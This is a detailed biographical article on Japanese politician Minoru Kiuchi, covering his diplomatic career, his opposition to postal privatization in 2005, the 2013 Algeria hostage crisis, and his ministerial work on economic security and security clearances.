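# Minoru Kiuchi: from diplomat to Japan's minister for economic security and science

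## Diplomat, independent candidate and opponent of postal privatization, 1989–2005

Minoru Kiuchi (born 1965) is a Japanese politician and a member of the lower house of parliament for the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Since October 2025 he has been Minister of State for Economic and Fiscal Policy and minister in charge of growth strategy under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. She kept him in both posts when she reshuffled her cabinet in September 2026. That November she told him to press on with the guidelines for the 2027 budget, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *経済財政諮問会議* (2026), a record of her economic council.

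Kiuchi spent more than thirteen years as a diplomat before entering politics. He first won his seat as an independent and then joined the LDP. Within two years he had voted against postal privatization, the policy the party's leader cared about most, and lost both his seat and his place in the party.

### Parliament, party and ranks

Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two chambers. The lower chamber, the House of Representatives, is more powerful, and its choice of prime minister prevails. The prime minister can dissolve it and call an early election, but nobody can dissolve the upper house. In 2005 the lower house had 480 members, 300 elected in single-seat districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 180 elected from party lists. Parties can also put their district candidates on their lists, so some narrow losers still get seats. Independents can't win a seat this way because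 they have no party list. Kiuchi's district, Shizuoka 7th, covers part of the city of Hamamatsu, on the Pacific coast between Tokyo and Osaka, and the surrounding countryside, including mountain villages.

LDP members of the Diet long organised themselves into factions, lasting groups formed around a senior politician that raised money, bargained over cabinet posts and backed candidates for the party leadership. Until the 1990s each lower-house district had several seats, and LDP candidates backed by rival factions ran against one another. In the single-seat districts that followed, the party nominated only one candidate, which shifted power from the factions to whoever controlled the nomination. The party leadership used this power against Kiuchi in 2005.

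Politicians in government hold one of three ranks. In a ministry, these are, from lowest to highest, parliamentary vice-minister, state minister and minister, who sits in the cabinet. In Kiuchi's case, "Minister of State" means a cabinet member who holds a policy portfolio in the Cabinet Office and does not head a ministry. According to his official CV, the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *KIUCHI Minoru*, he has served at all three ranks, becoming a parliamentary vice-minister in 2012, a state minister in 2014 and a Minister of State in 2024.

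### From the Foreign Ministry to Hamamatsu

Kiuchi joined the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in April 1989, straight after graduating in international relations from the University of Tokyo. He already spoke German, having lived in Bonn between the ages of six and ten. In 1990 the ministry sent him to the University of Augsburg to study political science and improve his German, and in 1992 it posted him for three years to the embassy in Bonn, still the seat of government after reunification. From 1996 to 2000 he was the official German interpreter for Emperor Akihito and for two prime ministers, Ryutaro Hashimoto and Keizo Obuchi. Kiuchi's own profile mentions the interpreting, as does Boston Global Forum's *Minister Minoru Kiuchi*, a promotional sketch from the host of a conference that featured him. This account of his career therefore relies on him and his hosts, though such a job would be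 hard to invent.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *城内実日本成長戦略担当相はどんな人か* (2026), a newspaper profile based on Diet records, adds two roles from his entry on the lower house's website. He was the senior official under a division head, and he served in the International Peace Cooperation Corps, through which Japan staffs peacekeeping and election missions abroad.

He resigned from the ministry in November 2002, a year before the next general election. He asked his first question in parliament on 2 March 2004, in a budget subcommittee, and began by describing his change of career. He said that he had spent fourteen years in the ministry, and that from abroad or from Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government quarter, one does not feel close to the troubles of hill country or to how people there live. Walking his district, he said, had made him feel those troubles. He then asked about Shizuoka's roads, ports and airport.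 Such remarks are common among new members, but his argument about the post office fifteen months later began with the same concern for people in hill country.

In the November 2003 election, Kiuchi ran as an independent in Shizuoka 7th. The governing coalition already had a candidate there, the sitting member Hiroshi Kumagai, who led the New Conservative Party, a small partner of the LDP. Kiuchi won with 46.78 percent of the vote, ahead of Kumagai with 27.88 percent and Michiko Higuchi of the Democratic Party of Japan, the main opposition party, with 20.71 percent. He was one of only eleven independents elected nationwide. He joined the LDP after entering the Diet, but having won without its endorsement may have made it easier for him to imagine keeping the seat without it.

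### The postal bills

Junichiro Koizumi, the prime minister at the time, had made postal privatization his life's cause. Katsuya Okada, who led the Democratic Party of Japan in 2005, once reviewed everything Koizumi had said and written in nearly thirty years in parliament. He recalls in *最後まで噛み合わなかった郵政民営化論議* (2017) that the vast majority of it concerned the post office.

Japan Post, the state corporation that ran the postal service from 2003, was also a savings bank and a life insurer. It had about 24,700 post offices and was Japan's largest employer. Its savings and insurance arms held 350 trillion yen, over three trillion dollars at the time. Okada explains how these holdings grew. After the war, private capital was scarce and the country needed infrastructure, so the state collected small savings through post offices and passed them through a government fund to public corporations. Because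 the fund in effect guaranteed principal and interest, postal savings could expand without bearing any risk, long after the shortage of capital had ended. Money that private firms might have used went to public bodies that often used it badly.

Koizumi's case had three parts, which the Tokyo think tank Genron NPO set out after he won re-election as party leader in 2003 on a promise to privatize by April 2007. The first was that privatization would end this flow of money at its source. The government had already stopped obliging the post office to deposit its savings with the state fund in 2001. The second was that the private sector should do whatever it can do. While campaigning in August 2005, he asked a crowd why civil servants were needed to provide postal services, according to Taipei Times' *Koizumi hits the campaign trail to sell postal reform* (2005). The third was that privatization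 would weaken former prime minister Hashimoto's faction of the LDP, for which postmasters and other party members in the postal business gathered votes.

The government sent the Diet six bills. One set out the privatization, and four others created a holding company, a mail company, a company to run the post office counters, and an agency to manage old savings and insurance contracts. The sixth revised existing law. The Prime Minister's Office's outline of that bill, *郵政民営化法等の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律案要綱*, lists thirteen statutes for repeal, starting with the Postal Savings Act of 1947. The savings bank and the insurer did not get their own statutes. According to the Office's summary of the package, *郵政民営化関連法律案の概要*, they would begin as subsidiaries of the holding company, under special rules and the oversight of a five-member expert committee. The special rules would lapse in 2017 at the latest,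 or earlier if the holding company had sold all its shares in them. The two companies would then operate under the same banking and insurance laws as their competitors.

Opponents wanted different things. Okada agreed with much of the diagnosis but wanted to shrink the postal business while keeping it a public corporation. Rengo, the national trade union confederation, called the plan privatization for its own sake and questioned whether the business could survive it. The loudest critic inside the LDP was Shizuka Kamei, a former party policy chief who had once run against Koizumi for the leadership. In January 2005 he said on television, "Nobody wants it," and talked of removing Koizumi as party head if Koizumi persisted, according to The Japan Times' *Kamei may seek Koizumi ouster*.

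Another complaint concerned procedure. Shukan Shincho's *特別レポート「『小泉改革』は幻想に過ぎない」* (2005), a hostile magazine piece published during the election campaign, reported that the main bill alone ran to more than 200 articles and that the full package made a stack about ten centimetres thick. When Okada asked Koizumi in a debate whether he had read it all, Koizumi answered that he had read the outline and that no politician in the capital read such things in full.

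### Kiuchi's argument

Kiuchi put his own doubts to ministers on 7 June 2005, in the lower-house committee on the postal privatization bills. According to minutes quoted by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, he stressed that he had attended well over ninety percent of the meetings of the party's joint group on the postal service. He was concerned about whether customers would keep getting the service wherever they lived, and whether postal workers could carry on "with pride".

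To illustrate his concern about service, Kiuchi cited a village of fewer than 1,200 people in his district, where he had held a meeting for constituents. The primary school and the farm co-operative's branch were closing, and the post office risked becoming the only financial institution there. His concern was more about banking than mail, since a private savings bank answers to shareholders and a counter serving a thousand villagers would be an obvious one to close.

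He also argued that once the holding company had sold every share in the savings bank, somebody could buy the bank up if its share price fell. He cited New Zealand, which had sold its own post office bank to an Australian one in 1989 and whose state-owned postal company opened a new bank in 2002. He asked Heizo Takenaka, the minister responsible for the privatization, and his colleagues whether there should be some limit on foreign ownership. The government's own summary shows why someone might ask this, since a company with no special legal status would hold the country's largest pool of household savings once the transition ended.

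Kiuchi's questions were moderate. A cap on foreign shareholders only makes sense if a company's shares are for sale, so in asking about one he was taking the sale for granted and asking about its terms. His question about rural service was also about terms, since a law can require a private firm to provide it. His worry about morale is harder to address in a bill, and also harder to test. His questions suggest that he might have voted for a different package.

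The worry about rural banking had some basis. The law passed in 2005 required nationwide service for mail but not for savings and insurance, and the Diet extended the requirement to basic financial services when it amended the law in 2012. In the upper house committee's debate on that amendment, Saori Yoshikawa of the Democratic Party of Japan raised a problem Kiuchi had not stressed. She complained that a single post office building now had one boss for the counter company and another for the mail company, and that each company had its own administrative costs (minutes, *総務委員会(2012年4月26日) 議事録*, 2012).

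Postmasters' support is useful in a rural district whatever a politician's faction, but the minutes don't show how much this influenced Kiuchi's opposition to privatization. The LDP rebels were easy to dismiss as defenders of a political machine because Hashimoto's faction relied partly on postal votes. That description fits Kiuchi poorly if, as Kamei later wrote, he belonged to the Seiwa Seisaku Kenkyukai, the faction Koizumi came from.

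### The vote and the election of 2005

The lower house passed the bills by 233 votes to 228 on 5 July 2005, in an open ballot that recorded Kiuchi as voting against. The bills would have failed if three supporters had switched sides. In a statement that the engineering union JAM printed the next day in *連合「郵政民営化法案の衆議院通過」で談話発表* (2005), Rengo counted 37 LDP members who voted no and another fourteen who opposed the bills but stayed away or walked out. It concluded that the house had in effect rejected the bills. Rengo was campaigning against them and overstated the result, since those fourteen had chosen not to vote no, but its count does show how few votes Koizumi had to spare.

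The main source for the party's efforts to persuade Kiuchi is Kamei, who wrote about him in his magazine column in August 2019. According to Kamei, Shinzo Abe, then deputy secretary-general of the LDP and later prime minister, repeatedly tried to change Kiuchi's mind, and the party leadership telephoned for days without Kiuchi answering. Kamei praises him as one of the few members of the Diet with backbone. He was writing fourteen years later about an ally in a fight he had helped to lead, and he had founded a new party with other rebels after they lost. Heavy pressure on a first-term member is easy to believe, since the margin was only five votes. Kiuchi's vote is recorded in the minutes, but Kamei is the only source for the unanswered calls and Abe's involvement.

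Kiuchi explained to another committee in June 2012 that when a party tells a member of the Diet to support something, the member should do so if it is right and oppose it if it is wrong. He gave the postal bills as an example.

In August the upper house voted the bills down. Koizumi could not dissolve the upper house, so he dissolved the lower house, which had passed the bills, and called an election for 11 September that was in effect a referendum on postal privatization. The LDP leadership refused to nominate the members who had voted no and ran new candidates, whom the press called "assassins", against them. In *小選挙区制の「定着」* (2006), the political scientist Yoshihiko Takenaka writes that the prime minister and the party executive ran the campaign with little regard for the factions or the local branches, some of which rebelled. Many observers considered the campaign an anomaly. Takenaka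 quotes the American scholar Gerald Curtis, who thought no other politician could copy Koizumi's way of driving out opponents, but Takenaka allows that later historians might see more significance in it.

In Shizuoka 7th, the "assassin" candidate was Satsuki Katayama, a career Finance Ministry official who would sit in the same cabinet as Kiuchi twenty years later. Koizumi promoted her as a "Madonna of reform", according to The Japan Times' *Koizumi's children find the tables turned* (2009). Kiuchi again ran as an independent rather than join either of the small parties that other rebels had founded. Katayama won with 36.77 percent of the vote to Kiuchi's 36.45 percent, a margin of 748 votes. Takuya Abe of the Democratic Party of Japan received 26.78 percent.

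His share of the vote had fallen by ten points since 2003, but he only narrowly lost to the official candidate of a party that was winning one of the largest victories in its history on postal privatization, the issue over which it had dropped him. This suggests that he had a strong personal following in the district. It does not show that the district agreed with him on the issue, because the two candidates who opposed Koizumi's bills, with more than 60 percent of the vote between them, did so for quite different reasons. Since he was not on a party list, his close second place did not win him a seat.

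Kiuchi left the LDP in October 2005, the month the new Diet passed the postal bills. He won the district back from Katayama in 2009, again as an independent, and rejoined the party in 2012.

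## Return to parliament and to the LDP, 2005–2024

### Four years without a seat

After losing the September 2005 election, Kiuchi took teaching work. He became a visiting professor at Takushoku University in April 2006 and joined the staff of Seisa Kokusai high school that December, according to the official record that Nihon Jiji Shimbun consulted. He spent much of his remaining time canvassing Shizuoka 7th. In his autobiography, he describes these years as formative, writing that they let him talk to people in the remotest parts of the district and that being short of money got him into the habit of getting around on foot.

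The LDP lost power in the general election of 30 August 2009, winning 119 of the 480 seats to the Democratic Party of Japan's 308. Kiuchi was one of only six independents elected, with 52.09 percent of the vote in his district. Takeshi Saiki, the Democratic candidate, received 25.41 percent, and Satsuki Katayama, who had beaten Kiuchi in 2005, received 21.79 percent. A profile of Kiuchi in the magazine *セキュリティ研究* (2010) put his lead at 75,000 votes over Katayama and 66,000 over Saiki, which is consistent with these percentages.

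Between 2005 and 2009, Katayama's share of the vote fell by fifteen points and Kiuchi's rose by nearly sixteen. The Democratic share slipped by a point, even though the party won its greatest national victory in 2009. Vote shares can't show which individuals changed sides, but voters who had tired of the LDP government seem to have mostly switched to Kiuchi, a former LDP member, rather than to the Democrats.

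### An independent among Abe's conservatives

Kiuchi joined a three-member parliamentary group led by Takeo Hiranuma, a former trade minister who had also voted against the postal bills. A chamber allots committee seats and speaking time to parliamentary groups. A group often matches a party, but its members can belong to different parties or to none.

He also worked closely with LDP members. In February 2010 a conservative study group renamed itself Sosei Nippon, roughly "Creation Japan", and Kiuchi became one of its deputy secretaries-general. He told *セキュリティ研究* that it had about eighty members, mostly from the LDP, and usually met at the party's headquarters. Its chairman was Shinzo Abe, who had tried to talk Kiuchi out of his vote in 2005. Kiuchi confirmed this in the interview and said it had been truly hard to resist a man expected to become the next prime minister. He also said he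 had belonged to Koizumi's faction, the Seiwa Seisaku Kenkyukai, and had naturally favoured privatization until he studied the details.

His language about the postal bills had become much harsher. In 2005 he had asked ministers for a cap on foreign shareholders, but now he called the package a bill to sell out the country and said it would hand the whole population's savings to foreign financiers for next to nothing. He wanted the state to keep firm control of the shares so that no American life insurer could take over the business.

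He applied the same argument to the economy as a whole. He said Koizumi and his minister Heizo Takenaka had widened the gap between rich and poor by making large and tiny companies compete under the same rules. He contrasted a "hunting" society, fond of war and money games, with a "farming" one, in which those who work hard earn a tenth more, those who slack earn a tenth less, and everyone gets by. He drew some practical conclusions from this metaphor. He wanted separate room in the market for small firms and local banks. He also wanted the government to put less effort into its public hearings on spending cuts and invest three trillion yen, about 33 billion dollars at the time, in developing new energy technology with private companies.

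Two years later, in his blog post *デフレ* (2012), he argued that falling prices and incomes reinforce each other and that inflation of two to three percent a year would help growth. The Bank of Japan adopted a two percent target in January 2013, after Abe had campaigned for one. In a post about the Osaka politician Toru Hashimoto's election victory, Kiuchi complained that people had reduced the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact then under negotiation, to a contest between farming and export industries. He compared Hashimoto's technique to Koizumi's, which was to shout "Reform!" and call every opponent a reactionary.

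### The dispute over a human rights commission

Sosei Nippon campaigned against three measures that the new government might bring in: local voting rights for permanent foreign residents, separate surnames for married couples, and a new body to help victims of human rights violations. Kiuchi told his interviewer that such bills could dismantle the Japanese state. He put most of his parliamentary effort into the human rights body. Of the 249 remarks he made for Hiranuma's group between November 2009 and December 2011, Nihon Jiji Shimbun found 162 in the lower house's Judicial Affairs Committee.

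The plan predated the Democratic government. A United Nations committee recommended in 1998 that Japan create an independent human rights body, and Koizumi's government submitted a bill in March 2002. The bill lapsed when Koizumi dissolved the lower house in October 2003, according to a Cabinet Office chronology, *人権擁護法案をめぐる動向について*. It would have let a commission investigate discrimination and abuse by officials or private citizens, with fines to enforce its inquiries, according to the Justice Ministry's outline. An LDP committee reviewed the proposal clause by clause in 2005, but Kiuchi later said the review had not dispelled his concerns.

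The Democrats proposed a milder system. The Justice Ministry's *新たな人権救済機関の設置について* (2011) proposed a commission within the ministry but legally independent of the government, in line with the Paris Principles, the United Nations standards for such bodies. It would offer mediation and arbitration. Nobody would have to cooperate with its investigations, and for the time being it would not go to court to stop a violation. The ministry would review the system after five years.

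Kiuchi questioned six justice ministers about this. In May 2012 he published a digest of their answers, *人権救済法案に関する論点と歴代大臣の主な答弁*, adding his own verdict after each group of answers. He chose the extracts, but quoted the ministers at enough length to make their case clear.

They first argued that the existing Human Rights Bureau lacked independence, because it was part of the Justice Ministry, which also runs the prisons, where some complaints arise. They also pointed to gaps in the law. Japan had statutes on child abuse and employment, but none that covered many cases of bullying or handing out defamatory leaflets. A victim could sue, but a court awards damages after the harm is done, whereas an official who steps in early might stop bullying from getting worse. Keiko Chiba, the first of the six, added that nobody knew how many victims never came forward.

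Kiuchi answered that ending discrimination was very important but that better individual statutes would do more good. He said that the existing system resolved more than 99 percent of cases and that no other advanced country had a body so broad and so independent. Hideo Hiraoka, the fourth minister, cited a United Nations survey in which 47 human rights institutions said they could take complaints about any individual right. Kiuchi replied that many of them were in countries with poor human rights records. That is a fair point about the survey, but it doesn't settle whether the design is bad.

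Kiuchi's main worry was that the five-year review would give the commission powers of compulsion, which the ministers said it would not have. Toshio Ogawa, the fifth minister, told him that this would take a new law, which the Diet would have to debate. Kiuchi noted that Ogawa had not ruled it out. That proves little, since no minister could have bound a future parliament, but the fines in the 2002 bill gave Kiuchi some reason for suspicion.

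Kiuchi's argument about definitions was stronger. The ministry's December 2011 outline of the bill defined a violation as an act against a particular person that a court would also find unlawful. Kiuchi asked why anyone but a court should decide that in a dispute between private citizens. Ogawa said that the commission, unlike the courts, would give guidance and mediate. Kiuchi feared that officials with a political motive could label lawful conduct a violation in the name of prevention.

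Some supporters of a commission shared part of this concern. The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom, a left-wing group, wrote in its February 2012 opinion on the outline that it would welcome an independent body able to act against abuses by the state. But it strongly opposed a clause on "acts that promote discrimination", which covered publishing information that identifies members of a group to encourage discrimination against them. The association thought nobody could define such acts clearly.

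On 15 June 2012 Kiuchi told the committee that this was his eleventh round of questions on the subject and that he would support the bill if he heard a persuasive answer. Given what he had said about dismantling the state, it seems unlikely that any answer would have satisfied him. The government submitted a bill that November, a week before it dissolved the lower house, and the bill lapsed.

### Back into the party

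At the same meeting in June, Kiuchi cited his vote on postal privatization to support his rule that a member should oppose the party when it is wrong. By then he was sitting with the LDP again.

Kiuchi returned to the LDP in two steps, beginning with its parliamentary group. Hiranuma had left their group in 2010 to help found a new party, and the two remaining members, Kiuchi and Ryuji Koizumi, later merged into the LDP's group. Kiuchi was still speaking for the old group in December 2011. Nihon Jiji Shimbun found minutes showing that in February 2012 he introduced himself in committee as a member of "the Liberal Democratic Party and Assembly of Independents". That group was open to people outside the party, as its name suggests, so the minutes do not show that he had rejoined the LDP itself by then.

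Kiuchi rejoined the LDP sometime in 2012, before the general election that December. One account links his return to Abe's bid to become prime minister again, which suggests he rejoined before Abe won the party leadership in September, but it gives no exact date. Kiuchi stood as the official LDP candidate in December and won 59.60 percent of the vote, forty points ahead of Saiki. He has held the seat since, winning 70.93 percent in 2014 and 65.80 percent in 2017.

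It is unclear whether he ever again acted on his rule about defying the party. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reviewed all 1,624 of his recorded remarks but reported his own vote only on the postal bills.

### The hostage crisis in Algeria

Abe returned to office on 26 December 2012 and made Kiuchi parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs. On 16 January 2013, Islamist militants attacked a natural gas plant near In Amenas, in the Algerian Sahara, and took workers hostage. JGC, a Japanese engineering company, was working at the plant, and seventeen Japanese were caught up in the attack.

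Kiuchi was in Croatia on official business. That afternoon the government told him to go to Algeria, he recalled that spring in an interview with 公共空間, a Kyoto University magazine. The interview gives his arrival as around midday on 18 January, while another account places him there on the 17th, the day Algerian forces began their assault on the plant. Either way, he had very little time to influence the assault.

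His task was to find out what had happened to the Japanese workers, press Algeria to put the hostages' lives first, and get the survivors home. The United States and Britain made the same request about the hostages. Algeria stormed the plant without telling Japan beforehand and ignored its appeals to stop. On 18 January the Foreign Ministry in Tokyo summoned the Algerian ambassador (Griffith, 2013, *Japan summons Algeria envoy as PM heads home*). Abe broke off a tour of Southeast Asia and landed shortly after four the next morning. Two hours later he was chairing a crisis meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

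Kiuchi said that reliable information was the hardest thing to get. Al Jazeera was reporting death tolls that may have come from the militants. When Algerian state television announced that the military operation was over, he had no way to go and check. The Algerian foreign ministry briefed him, but not well enough for him to understand the whole incident. He pooled information with American and British officials, but had the impression that Japan knew more than they did. Kiuchi took a leading part in a joint demand by eight of the countries with citizens at the plant, including Britain and France, that Algeria release information faster.

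Kiuchi eventually reached the plant and said he was the first senior foreign-affairs official to get in. On 21 January the government's spokesman announced that Kiuchi was travelling with JGC's president after Algeria had supplied information about the Japanese workers, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2013). Kiuchi saw the bodies of Japanese victims in a hospital the same day. Ten of the seventeen Japanese had died.

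A more senior politician, Shunichi Suzuki, then took over some of the talks. Suzuki was the state minister for foreign affairs and Abe's special envoy. The Japanese embassy's list of events in Algeria shows that Kiuchi met the interior minister on 23 January, while Suzuki met the foreign minister that day and the prime minister the next. Kiuchi reportedly also negotiated with the foreign minister and the prime minister, which is plausible, since he had been in the country for several days. A government plane left Algiers on 24 January, taking survivors and the dead back to Japan. Kiuchi stayed until the 26th to oversee the identification and return of the victims.

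In the magazine interview he defended the decision to send a politician. He said a politician can negotiate on the government's responsibility and could even offer to take an exhausted hostage's place. He thought that his rank, translated into English as "vice-minister", had put pressure on Algeria and won Japan some consideration. He also said that professional politicians working with professional officials had produced quick results. His rank may well have helped him get into the plant and bring people home, but there is no sign that it affected the assault.

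The crisis also led him to call for a debate on military rescues. He suggested that Japan consider sending small military transport planes, letting troops use weapons to free its citizens, and operating jointly with other countries. He acknowledged that such a mission would face constitutional obstacles and need the host country's consent. Algeria had refused all foreign help.

### China and technology

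Kiuchi criticized the Democrats as weak in foreign policy, above all towards China. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler had rammed Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain, then released him under Chinese pressure. Kiuchi told 公共空間 that Abe's government would be firm and calm, and that Japan should never take the islands issue to the International Court of Justice, because that might concede that a dispute existed. His interviewer was unimpressed and commented that Japan ought to look beyond attitude and discuss the overall design of its foreign policy.

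He had been more specific about China before he took office. In October 2012, after anti-Japanese riots in several Chinese cities, he published *対中外交の要諦とは* (2012), a post in Japanese and English that proposed three ways to "annoy" China. Japan should discourage companies from making new investments there and subsidise those already there to move to Vietnam and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It should raise the treatment of Tibetans, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement in every international forum. It should also freeze its remaining aid to China because, he argued, it made no sense to help a country with a larger economy than Japan's. The same month, in *IMF・世銀総会* (2012), he criticised China for keeping its currency unfairly cheap.

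The human rights proposal was a tactic, but it also reflected Kiuchi's interest in human rights abroad. That April he had hurriedly translated into English a resolution by Diet members on the oppression of Tibetans, so that people abroad could read it. In May he met Rebiya Kadeer, then president of the World Uyghur Congress, at a lunch at LDP headquarters, which he described in *ウイグルと「核心的利益」* (2012). This interest seems inconsistent with his campaign against a commission at home, although he would have said that he objected to the commission's powers and not to its purpose.

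By the spring of 2013, as a member of the government, he was saying that economic and personal exchanges with China would continue, and he did not repeat the call to move factories out. He raised the issue of dependence again before the 2021 G7 summit, this time over technology, when he joined some seventy legislators from Europe and the United States in a letter. It urged their leaders to be tough on China and to "avoid becoming dependent" on it for technology, including artificial intelligence and 5G mobile networks. Norbert Röttgen, a German member of parliament, and Anthony Gonzalez, an American congressman, had started the letter.

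Kiuchi's earlier remarks on technology had been about its potential benefits. When Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for creating stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue, Kiuchi wrote a post welcoming the discovery as a boost to Japan's medical industry and a benefit to humanity.

### Government and party posts, 2013–2024

Kiuchi had left the Foreign Ministry post by 7 November 2013, when he spoke for the LDP in the lower house on a bill to protect state secrets. He supported the principle of the bill, arguing that ministries would not share intelligence with the new National Security Council unless the law guarded against leaks. He also argued that a leak of material from a foreign agency would be especially dangerous.

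He returned to the ministry as state minister from September 2014 to October 2015. According to his April 2015 newsletter, he had visited 21 countries as vice-minister and seven more in his first five months as state minister, including Armenia, which no Japanese state minister for foreign affairs had visited before. He also spoke on Pacific security at the Munich Security Conference in February 2015. The newsletter is campaign material, and the number of countries he visited is little evidence of what he achieved there. According to the newsletter, he also remained active on postal issues as an officer of a league of Diet members that promoted new uses for post offices. He told the league's general meeting how much postal services mattered in depopulated areas.

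From September 2016 he chaired the lower house's special committee on North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens. He was state minister for the environment from October 2018 to September 2019, and took part in the G20 ministers' climate talks at Karuizawa. In late 2021 he became chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, where he handled the agreement on Japan's contribution to the cost of American bases. He has led the party's Shizuoka branch since May 2022. A committee chair mostly runs the meetings, so the 276 remarks that Nihon Jiji Shimbun counted during his two chairmanships are weak evidence of his opinions.

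Accounts conflict on whether Kiuchi belonged to a faction after 2012. One says he consistently refused to join one after his return, and in 2020 backed Yoshihide Suga, who also had no faction, for the party leadership. Another lists him as a member of Hiroshi Moriyama's faction until it dissolved in January 2024. Both could be true if he joined Moriyama's faction after the 2020 contest, but neither gives a joining date. His membership of Koizumi's faction before 2005 is better attested, since he spoke of it himself. He had no faction when he entered the cabinet in October 2024, though most of the LDP's factions had disbanded by then.

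## Minister for economic security, science and space, from October 2024

### A first cabinet post

Shigeru Ishiba became prime minister on 1 October 2024, four days after beating Sanae Takaichi for the party leadership. He brought Kiuchi, then 59, into the cabinet for the first time. Kiuchi succeeded Takaichi as minister for economic security, the policy of protecting supply chains, key technologies and sensitive information from foreign pressure or leaks.

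Kiuchi was not an obvious ally of the new prime minister, Ishiba. He had been close to Shinzo Abe, whom Ishiba often criticised, and had backed Yoshihide Suga against Ishiba in the 2020 leadership contest. His appointment may have been a gesture to Abe's old supporters. Reuters' *New Japan PM appoints Abenomics proponent as finance minister* (2024) described Ishiba's choice of Katsunobu Kato as finance minister as an apparent balancing act to calm worries about economic strategy. But seniority would explain Kiuchi's promotion just as well. He had won six elections, and LDP members of the lower house usually expect a cabinet post after five or six.

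The cabinet first met late that evening. Ishiba's basic policy promised stronger economic security and support for innovation, without details. According to the minutes, the chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, told ministers to follow the government's line, because anything they said in interviews, lectures or social media posts would count as a statement by a member of the Ishiba cabinet. Kiuchi had blogged bluntly in opposition, but his statements as minister are therefore better evidence of the government's position than of his own.

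Ishiba called an election for 27 October, in which the LDP and its partner Komeito lost their majority in the lower house. Kiuchi kept his seat, winning for the seventh time. The Diet chose Ishiba as prime minister again on 11 November, and he reappointed Kiuchi with the same portfolios.

### What the minister controlled

Kiuchi was responsible for five areas: economic security, science and technology, space, intellectual property, and "Cool Japan", the promotion of Japanese popular culture and other attractions abroad. Prime Minister Ishiba added artificial intelligence in September 2025. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists two titles for Kiuchi's economic security role because he worked through both the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister directly, and the Cabinet Office.

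A Cabinet Office (2024) table of responsibilities lists three security laws under Kiuchi. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers supplies of critical goods, key infrastructure, research on key technologies and secret patents. The other two concern sensitive economic information and the use of land near important sites. His science portfolio included the government's main science council, the Atomic Energy Commission, medical research strategy and the disposal of chemical weapons that the Japanese army had abandoned. In the Cabinet Secretariat (2025), he also oversaw the state secrets system and plans for a "Global Startup Campus". His colleague Manabu Sakai was responsible for ocean policy and the Science Council of Japan, the national academy.

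A minister of this kind has a wide remit but few direct powers. He can ask other ministries for documents and explanations and make recommendations to them, but he can't give them orders or spend their budgets. He can also draft strategies, prepare bills and chair meetings at which ministries settle their differences. Universities and the space agency get most of their public money through the education and science ministry, the economy ministry runs export controls, and the finance ministry draws up the budget. Kiuchi shared his parliamentary vice-minister with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for children.

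This makes it hard to say which policies were his. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, listed the changes in the field between December 2024 and December 2025. They included tighter export controls on goods with possible military uses, a review of foreign investment rules, "active" cyber defence, a revised list of critical goods and the security clearance system. Kiuchi was directly responsible for the last two while in office, and other ministers ran most of the rest.

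The combination of jobs is not fixed. By November 2026, Kimi Onoda was responsible for economic security, while Toshiharu Furukawa was responsible for science, space, intellectual property and digital affairs, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers*.

Kiuchi's work on Cool Japan was largely publicity. In May 2025 he appeared on stage at the Osaka Expo dressed as the hero of the manga *Cyborg 009* and argued that popular culture could bring tourists to Japan's regions.

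### The K Program

Under the K Program, the government chooses technologies that it considers important to economic security. Two public funding agencies, one under the education and science ministry and the other under the economy ministry, then invite research proposals from universities, institutes and companies and pay for the work.

Kiuchi described the programme in an interview with the Japanese paper *The Science News*. One of those agencies, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), published the interview in English as *Proactively promoting the importance of innovation and Japan's strengths* (2025). The government had selected 50 technologies so far, in fields such as AI, quantum science, space and the oceans, and research on them was starting in stages. He wanted to add technologies for food security. Japan imports most of the raw materials for its animal feed and fertiliser,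 so officials were looking at ways to use less fertiliser and to use its ingredients more efficiently.

Fertiliser belongs beside quantum science if economic security is defined by dependence on imports. Its inclusion also fits Kiuchi's older views, since his website calls for Japan to grow more of its own food. But such a definition could justify almost any research. The list of 50 technologies is already long, and its length shows only how much the government wanted to cover. Kiuchi said the additions would follow discussions with experts and the ministries, but gave no date or budget.

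### Security clearances

Kiuchi was minister when Japan began issuing security clearances for economic information on 16 May 2025, under a law he had inherited. Takaichi had been in charge of the bill, which the Diet enacted in May 2024 with support mainly from the LDP, Komeito and the largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democrats, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Diet Enacts Security Clearance Bill*.

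The state secrets law, which Kiuchi had defended as a bill in 2013, already covered defence, diplomacy, espionage and counterterrorism. The new law extended official secrecy to matters such as critical infrastructure and advanced semiconductors, according to Kyodo News' *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes*. The government wanted standards closer to those of Western countries so that they would share more with Japan and Japanese companies could join international projects.

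According to the Cabinet Office's outline of the law, a ministry or agency can designate information as secret if it concerns key infrastructure or the supply of critical goods, is not public, and could harm national security if it leaked. Examples are weak points in a supply chain and plans for countering cyberattacks. A designation lasts up to five years, and the ministry can renew it, normally up to a total of thirty years. The ministry may pass the information to other parts of government or, under contract, to a company that meets its security standards.

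Only people with a clearance may handle the information. The person must first consent to a background check, which covers seven subjects:

- links to activities that could damage key infrastructure or supplies
- criminal and disciplinary record
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
- mental illness
- drinking
- debts and other finances

A clearance is valid for ten years. Leaking the information carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to five million yen (about 34,000 dollars in May 2025), or both. Anyone who already holds a clearance for state secrets doesn't need another.

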